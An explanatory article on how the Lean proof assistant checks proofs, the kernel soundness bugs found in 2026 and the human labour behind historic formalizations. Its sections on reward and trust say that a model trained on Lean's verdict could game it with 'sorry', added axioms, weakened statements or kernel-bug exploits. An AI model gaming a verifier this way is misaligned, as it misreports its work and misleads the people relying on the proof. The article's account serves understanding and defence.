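# Machine-checked mathematics and the human input it still needs

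## What does a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language precise enough for the program to check every step of a proof mechanically. Examples are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light. Putting a proof into such a language is called formalization, and for decades mathematicians did it by hand. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), formalized theorems include the four color theorem, the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and, since September 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem, whose formal proof an AI system wrote. Now that AI can produce formal proofs in bulk, how much people still have to contribute depends on what the mechanical check establishes.

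About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries. For example, if the list already contains A and "A implies B", then B may come next. Anyone can check such a list without understanding it, but hardly anyone writes one. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with proofs in Hilbert's form. Published proofs skip steps and rely on a reader who can fill them in. A proof assistant makes fully detailed proofs practical by filling in many of the small steps automatically and checking all of them.

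### Definition, statement, proof

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is now the proof assistant most mathematicians choose. Its language keeps apart three things that people tend to run together. A definition fixes what a word means:

```
import Mathlib

def IsEven (n : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ r : ℤ, n = r + r
```

The first line loads Lean's main library. The keyword `def` introduces a definition, here named `IsEven`. A colon means "has type", and ℤ is the type of the integers, so `(n : ℤ)` means that n is an integer. `Prop` is the type of propositions, so `IsEven n` is a claim about n. The symbol `:=` means "is by definition", and ∃ means "there exists". So an integer n is even if some integer r satisfies n = r + r.

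A statement makes a claim with the defined words:

```
def SumOfEvens : Prop :=
  ∀ m n : ℤ, IsEven m → IsEven n → IsEven (m + n)
```

Here ∀ means "for all" and → means "implies", so the statement is that for all integers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. Lean accepts these lines whether or not the claim is true. They would still compile if they ended with `IsEven (m + n + 1)`, which would make the statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, focuses on the difference between a statement Lean accepts and one that is true, because mathematicians habitually use "theorem" for both the statement and the proof.

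The proof is a separate piece of text:

```
theorem sumOfEvens : SumOfEvens := by
  intro m n hm hn
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The keyword `theorem` introduces `sumOfEvens` as the name of a proof of `SumOfEvens`. The word `by` begins a list of tactics, which are commands that carry out a proof step or reduce a goal to simpler goals. While someone writes the proof, the editor shows the current assumptions and, after the symbol ⊢, what remains to be proved. ZIB (2024), a tutorial from the Zuse Institute in Berlin, explains a slightly longer proof of the same fact step by step.

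The line `intro m n hm hn` takes two arbitrary integers m and n and names the assumptions that they are even `hm` and `hn`. The goal is now `⊢ IsEven (m + n)`. Each `obtain` line unpacks one of these assumptions. The first gives an integer s and the fact `hs` that m = s + s, and the second gives an integer t and the fact `ht` that n = t + t. The author then writes `use s + t` to supply the number r that the definition of evenness requires, which changes the goal to `m + n = s + t + (s + t)`. The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces m and n with s + s and t + t, leaving `s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)`. The tactic `ring` proves this using the ordinary rules of algebra, and no goal remains.

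### From tactics to the kernel

The tactics are instructions for building an object called a proof term, and the final check concerns only that term. Everything in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. As Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, `t : p` means "t is a proof of p", just as `n : ℤ` means "n is an integer". A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that something exists is a pair made of the thing itself and a proof that it has the required property.

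Someone who prefers to skip the tactics can write such a term directly:

```
theorem sumOfEvens' : SumOfEvens :=
  fun m n ⟨s, hs⟩ ⟨t, ht⟩ =>
    ⟨s + t, hs ▸ ht ▸ add_add_add_comm s s t t⟩
```

This is a function (`fun`). It takes two integers and a proof that each is even, with each proof written as a pair in angle brackets. It returns another pair, consisting of the number s + t and a proof that m + n equals twice that number. The tactic version produces a similar but longer term, because `ring` has to write out every law of algebra it uses.

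The kernel is the small part of Lean that does the final check. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum of machinery for building expressions in Lean's language and checking them. The kernel works out the type of each part of the term above, from the inside outwards. The library lemma `add_add_add_comm` states that a + b + (c + d) = a + c + (b + d) for any four numbers. Applied to s, s, t and t, it has the type `s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)`. The symbol ▸ substitutes equals for equals, and here it uses `hs` and `ht` to turn the left-hand side back into m + n. The kernel unfolds the definition of `IsEven` and finds that the pair of s + t and the resulting equation has the type `IsEven (m + n)`. The type of the whole function therefore matches `SumOfEvens`, and the kernel accepts it. If the term had used s * t as its number, the types would not have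 matched and the kernel would have rejected it.

The division of labour between producing a proof and checking it matters a good deal for AI, because the kernel has to check the resulting term even if a language model was guessing. The same is true of tactics, which may be long and full of bugs. Lean's reference manual points out that these bugs therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system.

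### Axioms and sorry

An axiom is a statement that Lean treats as proved although it has no proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, which Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* sets out:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician lumps related objects together, as in arithmetic modulo 7, related objects become equal.
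- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has at least one element, one may take an element of it.

Together these yield the law of the excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false, and with it proof by contradiction.

Users can declare their own axioms, including inconsistent ones. After the line `axiom unsound : False`, which postulates a proof of a falsehood, Lean accepts a proof that 1 = 0. The kernel is working correctly, because every statement follows from a falsehood.

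A proof can also be incomplete. Anyone can replace the tactics above with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. Authors use this to lay out a plan before they prove its parts. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. A `sorry` several files away is easy to miss because the editor puts blue check marks beside a proved theorem even if a lemma it relies on still contains one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends the command `#print axioms sumOfEvens`, which lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof, the list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

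The lemma `add_add_add_comm` comes from mathlib, the main community-built library of definitions and theorems for Lean. Anyone formalizing a new result can use its contents instead of starting from the axioms. In autoformalization, an AI system reads ordinary mathematical text, such as the PDF of a paper, and writes it in Lean.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. The method needs something that assigns the scores. For theorem proving, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) writes the score of a candidate proof y for a statement x as

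R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise,

and Lean computes it. Bugs and time-outs aside, this grader never passes a wrong proof and never fails a right one, which is what people mean when they call it a perfect verifier. It needs no human marker and no answer key, and it can grade the same model's attempts day and night.

Checking is also fast. Lean now ships with several kernels, and one of them checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in the library, so the kernel checks roughly 3,000 theorems a second. Running the tactics that build the terms takes considerably longer, but it doesn't take up anyone's time either.

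Finding a proof is harder than checking one. In the example, confirming that `s + t` works is routine once somebody has written the line `use s + t`. But that expression appears nowhere in the statement, and there are infinitely many expressions one could try. In an early post on formal mathematics, OpenAI gave this infinite choice of moves as one reason why a naive use of reinforcement learning was unlikely to succeed.

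Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Wei's conditions are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A proof assistant does very well on all but the last. Essays and medical judgements do badly on most of them, since fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it and a treatment's effect may take years to show.

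If a model is trained only on Lean's final verdict, a proof with one bad step scores 0, the same as gibberish, and the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. But Lean also identifies the earliest tactic that fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) used that information to reward individual steps, and two existing prover models did better in most settings than when trained on the verdict alone.

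The verifier alone is not enough for training. The set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* also requires theorem statements already written in Lean and a starting model that can prove at least some of them, and both must come from another source.

If a training run rewarded any file that compiles, a model could earn the reward by using `sorry`, adding its own axiom, or proving an easier statement under the original name. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For such cases it recommends comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement.

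### What a yes covers

When the kernel accepts a proof and the list of axioms is clean, the proof assistant has checked that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. For a long argument, this is a stronger guarantee than a human referee can usually give, but it covers only the formal statement, the precise claim written in Lean's language. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes translating an informal claim into a Lean statement that captures its meaning from proving that statement. The automatic check applies only to the proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn fellow mathematicians in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate from Lean is no evidence that the statement means what its reader thinks it means.

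A yes from the kernel leaves at least four things open:

- Whether the checker is right. The kernel is itself a program, and in August 2026 de Moura published two postmortems on bugs in it.
- Whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose the definition of `IsEven` had read `∃ r : ℤ, n = r`, with the second r missing. Every integer would then count as even, and `SumOfEvens` would still have a proof that the kernel accepts.
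- Whether anyone can reuse or understand the proof. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so five clear lines and five million unreadable ones earn the same verdict.
- Whether the theorem matters. The kernel's answer is the same for 1 + 1 = 2 as for Fermat's Last Theorem.

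## How far can the checker be trusted?

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, but there is a case for trusting it because it is small and only checks proofs. Since it rechecks whatever a tactic or a language model produces, someone who doubts a theorem has to worry only about the kernel's code, not the far larger body of code that produced the proof.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares two classic ways to isolate a trusted core. In the LCF design, named after a 1970s proof assistant, "theorem" is a protected data type. Other code can produce a theorem only by calling a small set of functions that carry out the rules of inference. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design, and they can discard a proof once they have the theorem. Lean and Rocq instead build the whole proof as a term, which another program can check later.

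Keeping the proof term allows a second program to check the proof. Lean can export its proof terms in a form that, as ammkrn explains, anyone can check without trusting the rest of Lean. A programmer can then write another kernel, preferably from scratch and in another language, and run the same proof through both. A false proof passes both only if it exploits a bug in each. The main external kernel is Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean itself. Slides from Lean (2026) explain that having several kernels is useful because when two disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, which neither would have revealed alone. By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, had 36 entries, including kernels in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

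### What the rules rest on

A bug-free kernel would enforce Lean's rules exactly, but it could still accept a proof of a false statement if the rules themselves allowed one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean is consistent has to assume something Lean cannot prove.

Lean's rules are about as trustworthy as a slightly extended form of set theory. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Carneiro's earlier proof that the rules are consistent provided that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, stays consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets, and ZFC cannot prove that any exist. Hales points mathematicians to a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which showed how to translate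 between set theory and a type theory like Lean's, also using inaccessible cardinals.

Carneiro's consistency proof was written for Lean 3. It doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 because Lean 4 added features, including nested inductive types, that change the theory. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean's most public failure also came from nested inductive types. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

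On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's standard false proposition, and reported the bug. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day.

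An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested when a member can contain, for example, a list of other members, as a branching tree does. The kernel handles such a type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. This step sometimes dropped part of the original definition, so the kernel never checked that part, and an ill-formed expression there could be used to prove any statement, even a false one. Lean's ordinary front end catches such expressions, so getting one to the kernel meant bypassing the front end with metaprogramming (Lean code that constructs other Lean code).

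de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls this an implementation bug and not a hole in Lean's theory. The rules forbid the ill-formed expression, and the program failed to enforce them. Adding the missing check was therefore enough, and proofs that never relied on such an expression still stand. A flaw in the rules would have been much worse, because every correct kernel would share it and no second checker could help.

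Nanoda checked the spot that the official kernel skipped, but its old version had an unrelated bug, a missing check elsewhere. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. The false proof exploited both bugs by placing an expression that the old nanoda accepted in the spot that the official kernel skipped. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was accidental but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same weeks because models had become strong enough to find them.

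Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part from the official code. A second kernel protects against a mistake in the first only if its author did not copy it.

### The bug hunt

Another kernel bug had come to light earlier in the same month as the Collatz bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026 describe it. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways.

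After Collatz, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to examine the kernel. It found more bugs, which the developers fixed in six changes to the code. Lean's release notes of August 10, 2026 class three of the six as soundness bugs, which could let someone prove a false statement, one as a possible soundness bug and two as neither. Only one of the six affected people who checked proofs with comparator.

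De Moura published a postmortem of the bug hunt on August 24, and Lean's release notes of September 14, 2026 list three further routes to a proof of `False`, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found to be equal and combined those answers in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- A test for whether an expression is a proposition answered "no" in cases where it should have rejected the expression, which switched off a safeguard.
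- A counter that Lean's runtime uses to manage memory could overflow and corrupt data.

All three bugs needed deliberately constructed input. Someone formalizing a theorem in good faith would be unlikely to trigger them by accident, so they give little reason to doubt mathlib. They do matter for proofs from untrusted sources. AI-written proofs fall into that category even when nobody intends to cheat, because a system rewarded for every accepted proof may exploit a kernel bug when that is easier than proving the theorem.

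### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, thinks the Lean community has drawn the wrong lesson from such episodes. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, July 30, 2026) argues that the LCF design made stored proofs unnecessary half a century ago. Paulson sees them as a cumbersome backup that can fail when the kernel does. People usually defend storing proofs because it allows independent checking, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also accepted the faulty proof.

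Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other bugs Selsam had found by then. This does not strictly give Paulson the missing example, since the AI system discovered those bugs, not nanoda. But who discovered them hardly matters to someone deciding whether to believe a proof, because nanoda would have rejected a false proof that relied on any of them.

The three bugs fixed in September make the record of second checkers more mixed. Nanoda caught two different exploits of the faulty memory of equalities, and the overflowing counter did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime. But nanoda accepted the false proof that used the faulty test for propositions. The developers believe lean4lean does not have that bug, though it did have the Collatz one. So the evidence favours running more than one additional checker.

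Paulson's other complaint seems to me to deserve a longer answer than it has had.

Proof assistants differ in how much the kernel has to do. In set theory or simple type theory, a proof assistant can start from very few principles and construct inductive types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel. Lean's history supports Paulson's case for a smaller kernel. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel across all of Lean 3's releases, and that bugs appeared after Lean 4's kernel gained nested inductive types and other features. Arthur Adjedj is now working on simpler kernels for Lean.

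The largest machine-written proofs are the hardest to recheck with external kernels. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, and its exported file in the Kernel Arena takes up 5.9 gigabytes. Some AI-written projects have more than 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current method of rechecking does not scale to developments of this size.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

One can go further than comparing programs and prove that a kernel never accepts a false statement. Carneiro began such a proof for lean4lean and found a soundness bug in the official kernel while working on it. But the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

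On October 15, 2026, de Moura announced that Lean now ships with con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean to come with a full consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that its types can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes everything proved true. Since `False` isn't true in any model, con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, as long as the program runs as written.

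The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof, so there is some circularity. The theorem is about con-leche's algorithm, so it does not rule out a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code or in the runtime it uses, and the overflowing counter was a runtime bug.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, is meant to narrow that gap. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way for both kernels to accept a false proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

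None of this costs speed. The Kernel Arena's figures from late November give the processor time each kernel needs for mathlib, calculated from the number of instructions it executes, and the number of invalid test proofs it rejects:

| Kernel | Language | Time for mathlib | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| official (4.35.0) | C++ | 33.7 min | 97 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 97 |
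| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 97 |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 min | 94 |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.6 min | 94 |

Con-leche and con-ron declined to judge the remaining three invalid proofs. Con-leche checks mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

### A fault outside the kernel

A false proof can pass Lean's checks without a bug in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault that the security company Trail of Bits found in one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a string, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. For an extremely large position in the string, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The company used it to "prove" Fermat's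 Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean showed its blue check marks.

The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without a kernel check, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this reliance on compiled code as an additional axiom, and anyone who ran `#print axioms` would have seen it listed with the three standard ones. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and repaired the remaining mismatch within five days.

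### Checking someone else's Lean

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, reduces the job of checking Lean code to four questions for anyone who receives it, especially if an AI system wrote it.

1. *Does the Lean statement match the informal one?* A person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Compile it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code could in principle delete files. This can take serious hardware. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
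3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* Run `#print axioms` on the main theorem and look for `sorryAx` or anything else beyond the three standard axioms.
4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* Run `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks the project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron as well as the official kernel. Use current versions, since an outdated nanoda was what let the Collatz proof through.

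Comparator automates much of this. The user supplies a trusted "challenge" file containing the statement, and a list of permitted axioms. According to Lean's documentation, comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term. It then replays the term through the kernel outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, and checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. The result is only as reliable as the sandbox and the challenge file. Because it also depends on the kernel, the Collatz bug worked even against comparator, as Lean's release notes of July 28, 2026 acknowledge. Lean's sample configuration has nanoda switched off, so a careful user would switch it on.

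Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how a website written by AI models checked its own 26 Lean files in November, using Buzzard's questions. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems now listed `Classical.choice`, an axiom the site had said they did not use, because Lean's library had changed. Only `#print axioms` revealed this change, since the list that `lake check` prints covers everything it exports, including Lean's own basic library. After repairs, all the kernels accepted all 26 files. AI agents did the reading and found thirteen places where the website claimed more than its files proved, none of which a kernel could have detected.

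## How much human labour did machine-checked proofs take before AI?

Before AI systems could write formal proofs, formalizing a major theorem took years. The best-known projects formalized the four color theorem, the odd-order theorem about finite groups, and the Kepler conjecture.

Two of these theorems already had computer-assisted proofs, which differ from formal proofs. In a computer-assisted proof, mathematicians argue on paper that a theorem holds if a long list of cases turns out a certain way, and a program then works through the cases. Human readers have to judge both the argument and the program. In a formal proof, a proof assistant checks every step, including the claim that any program used does what the argument needs. Some formal proofs, such as that of the odd-order theorem, involve no large computation.

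Running the program again is weak evidence that it is right because, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof*, a second run cannot reveal a mistake by the programmer, the most common cause of error. The formal proof also requires people to trust a program, but Buzzard (2022) argues in *What is the point of computers?* that few people ever used the one behind the original four color proof, so a bug in it could easily have gone unnoticed. The formal proof relies on Coq (now Rocq), which many people use for many different projects.

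### The four color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any map so that regions sharing a stretch of border have different colors. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but nobody spotted its mistake for ten years. The correct proof follows Kempe's plan.

Suppose some map needs five colors, and take such a map with as few regions as possible. We can assume that exactly three borders meet at every corner. Euler's formula (corners − borders + regions = 2) then implies that a region has 6 − 12/F sides on average, where F is the number of regions. This is below six, so some region has at most five sides. Kempe erased one or two of that region's sides, which gives a map with fewer regions. Four colors are enough for this map, because the original was the smallest exception. The last step is to put the region back and find a color for it, which works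 if the region has two, three or four sides. For a pentagon, Kempe first had to swap colors elsewhere on the map, and he overlooked that one swap can interfere with another.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976. They replaced the pentagon with 1,834 larger arrangements, called configurations. They showed that every configuration is reducible, meaning that a smallest exception cannot contain it, because a coloring of a smaller map would give a coloring of the whole. They also showed that the list is unavoidable, meaning that a smallest exception would have to contain at least one configuration from it, so there is no exception. A computer took more than a month to check reducibility, covering about a billion cases. Appel and Haken checked unavoidability by hand, working through some 10,000 cases.

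Many mathematicians were unhappy with the original computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, describes two kinds of criticism. Some had expected such a simple statement to have an elegant proof that explained why it was true, and instead got programs in assembly language. Others doubted the proof was correct, because programs often have bugs and the part done by hand turned out to contain several small errors. In 1995 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a shorter proof, with 633 configurations and with programs for both parts. That settled most of the doubts, but readers still could not check the programs just by reading them.

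In 2000 Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to verify part of the newer proof's code in Coq, mainly to test how fast Coq was. The attempt succeeded, but it showed only that the code met its specification, which could itself have been wrong. To rule that out, Gonthier had to formalize the entire proof. Gonthier finished in 2005, and the formalization was about 60,000 lines long.

The computation, which had caused much of the controversy, was the easiest part to formalize. Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible and proved in Coq that a "yes" from it is always correct. Coq could then run the program on all 633 configurations, the largest of which involve about 20 million cases, so nobody had to write a separate proof for each one. This part took a few months of part-time work, while the theory of planar maps took a few years.

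Planar maps were hard because the usual proofs rely on pictures. Mathematicians draw the map as a graph in the plane and use facts that anyone can see, for example that a closed loop has an inside and an outside. This fact is the Jordan curve theorem, and it is difficult to prove. Gonthier did without the pictures by using hypermaps, a structure from combinatorics. A hypermap has a finite set of points, called darts, which one can imagine as sitting in the corners of the regions. Three functions lead from dart to dart: f goes to the next corner of the same region, n goes around a point where regions meet, and e goes across a border. Applying f, then n, then e always leads back to the starting dart. Gonthier defined a hypermap as planar if

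E + N + F = D + 2C.

E, N and F count the cycles of the three functions, which correspond to borders, meeting points and regions. D is the number of darts and C is the number of separate pieces. For example, a triangle has three borders, three meeting points and two regions (the inside and the outside), with three darts in each region, so both sides of the equation equal 8. A program can check the equation by counting, without any geometry.

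Gonthier also had to prove facts that hardly anyone would bother to prove on paper. One was that if you cut a map in two along a ring, the whole map is planar exactly when both pieces are, which was much harder to prove than Gonthier had expected. Parts of the project written years apart relied on slightly different collections of facts about integers, lists and paths, and reconciling them took several more months of part-time work.

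The final step connected hypermaps to maps in the ordinary plane. Gonthier had originally planned to leave this step informal, but then anyone who wanted to know what the theorem meant would have had to study 5,000 lines of combinatorics. With the step formalized, they need to read only about 140 lines of basic topology and axioms for the real numbers.

### The odd-order theorem

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements, an identity element, and an inverse for every element. For example, the symmetries of a square form a group whose operation is carrying out one symmetry after another. The order of a finite group is its number of elements. A group is solvable if it can be broken down into pieces in which ab = ba always holds. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group of odd order is solvable, and their proof filled a whole issue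 of a journal.

Gonthier led a team of 15 that formalized a later, more streamlined proof of the Feit-Thompson odd order theorem in Coq. LRI, a French computer science laboratory, describes the project as six years of almost full-time work, starting in May 2006. The project showed that a proof assistant could handle entire books of mathematics, but it did little to settle whether the theorem was true. Buzzard points out that Thompson received a Fields Medal partly for the original proof, and would not have received it if there had been any doubt about that proof.

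The finished formalization of the Odd Order Theorem has more than 150,000 lines, with roughly 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. In *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report that almost 80 percent of its length is preliminary theory, including linear algebra, Galois theory and the representation of groups by matrices, which a paper proof can cite. Getting these libraries right also took the most time, because the team repeatedly reorganized what it had written.

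Much of that work was choosing how to represent familiar objects. On paper, mathematicians treat a subgroup both as part of a larger group and as a group in its own right, and switch between the two without comment. In Coq, giving every group its own type would have required explicit translations between types, so the team instead treated nearly all the groups in an argument as subsets of one large group with a single operation. Even two unrelated groups fit inside a larger one, the group of pairs with one element from each. But Buzzard notes that this approach does not work for the rings used in algebraic geometry, so people formalizing that subject had to find another solution.

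Some of the effort was optional. The team did not use the law of the excluded middle as an axiom. This ruled out the ordinary complex numbers, because no general method can decide whether two of them are equal, so the team constructed a smaller number system, the algebraic numbers, to use instead. In Buzzard's view such choices increased the work, and most later formalizers of research mathematics have not made them.

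Other Coq projects could reuse the libraries, but translating them to another proof assistant is very difficult. According to a page in Lean's package index, a benchmark of theorems to prove in Lean had no accepted proof of the odd-order theorem until July 2026.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stacked cannonballs. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They cut space into cells to reduce the problem to one ball and its near neighbours, and described each possible arrangement of neighbours by a planar graph. A computer listed all the graphs that a counterexample could have and ruled them out one at a time.

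The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. According to Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the referees worked for years until they were exhausted and quit. Every claim they checked in detail was essentially correct, and they became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But they could not check every step reliably, and the journal published the proof without their full certification. It did not appear in full until 2006.

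By then Hales had already started looking for a way around the referees. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. It became a collaboration between groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and finished in 2014. The official account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2015) by Hales, Adams and colleagues, has 22 authors and came out in a journal in 2017. The collaborators divided the proof into a text of about 300 pages and three computations:

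- *Graphs.* A group in Munich used Isabelle to prove that a list of 18,762 graphs covers every possible counterexample.
- *Linear programs.* HOL Light checked 43,078 systems of linear inequalities, which rule out the graphs on the list. This takes about 15 hours.
- *Nonlinear inequalities.* The proof needs nearly a thousand of these. Checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours, because HOL Light carries out even simple arithmetic as a series of logical deductions.

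Dividing the proof between two systems created extra work. The result about graphs exists only in Isabelle, while the rest of the proof is in HOL Light. Hales translated the statement of the result by hand and added it to the HOL Light part as an assumption. He calls this translation the weakest link in the project. The two parts also define planarity differently. In the Isabelle part, a graph is planar if a particular algorithm can generate it, while the HOL Light part defines planarity by an equation on Gonthier's hypermaps. To connect the two definitions, Hales had to prove in HOL Light that the algorithm was correct, a task he remembers as very unpleasant. The algorithm came from an old Java program that wasn't written with formalization in mind, and it had reached HOL Light by way of ML and Isabelle.

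Much of the work was ordinary mathematics. When Hales began expanding the 1998 argument in enough detail to formalize it, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to cut up space, which made the text much shorter but required longer computations. Hales rewrote the proof around it as a book-length blueprint, a detailed plan of the kind that many Lean projects have used since 2020. Every week Hales considered whether to improve the mathematics or formalize what was already there, and until shortly before the end Hales always concluded that improving the mathematics would help more.

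The project corrected hundreds of small errors and one serious error in the hardest part of the original text. It also uncovered a bug in the Java program that had not affected the 1998 proof but caused an early draft of the new version to miss two graphs. Because the collaborators formalized the rewritten proof, they note that they have not shown the original to be free of errors.

### Lines per day

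According to Hales, Flyspeck took about 20 work-years and produced half a million lines. That is 25,000 lines per person per year, or 100 lines a day with 250 working days in a year. The project took nearly 17 working days for each of the 300 pages of text, including the computations. Claude produced the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. At Flyspeck's rate, one person would need 520 years to write that many lines.

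Line counts are a crude measure of labour, though. Hales had macros that generated long stretches of proof from a few keystrokes, while the odd-order team spent much of its time reworking lines it had already written.

Another common measure is the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of a formalization divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who designed the early proof-checking language Automath and estimated the factor at 10 or 20. He thought it more important that the factor stayed constant further into a book. If it kept growing, advanced mathematics would soon be out of reach. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk measured three examples and found a value of about four. The factor depends on how much detail the informal text gives and how concisely the proof assistant can express it.

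The odd-order proof fits this pattern. About 250 pages of mathematics became 40,000 lines, or four to five formal lines for each line of text. But this count leaves out most of the libraries. Including them brings the total to 150,000 lines and the ratio to between 15 and 19. That overstates the factor, since the libraries also formalize material from other textbooks, but it better reflects the work a team faces without them. In a more extreme example from Buzzard, three mathematicians using Lean needed eight months and about 16,000 lines to define a perfectoid space, a concept from modern geometry, because so much of the background was missing.

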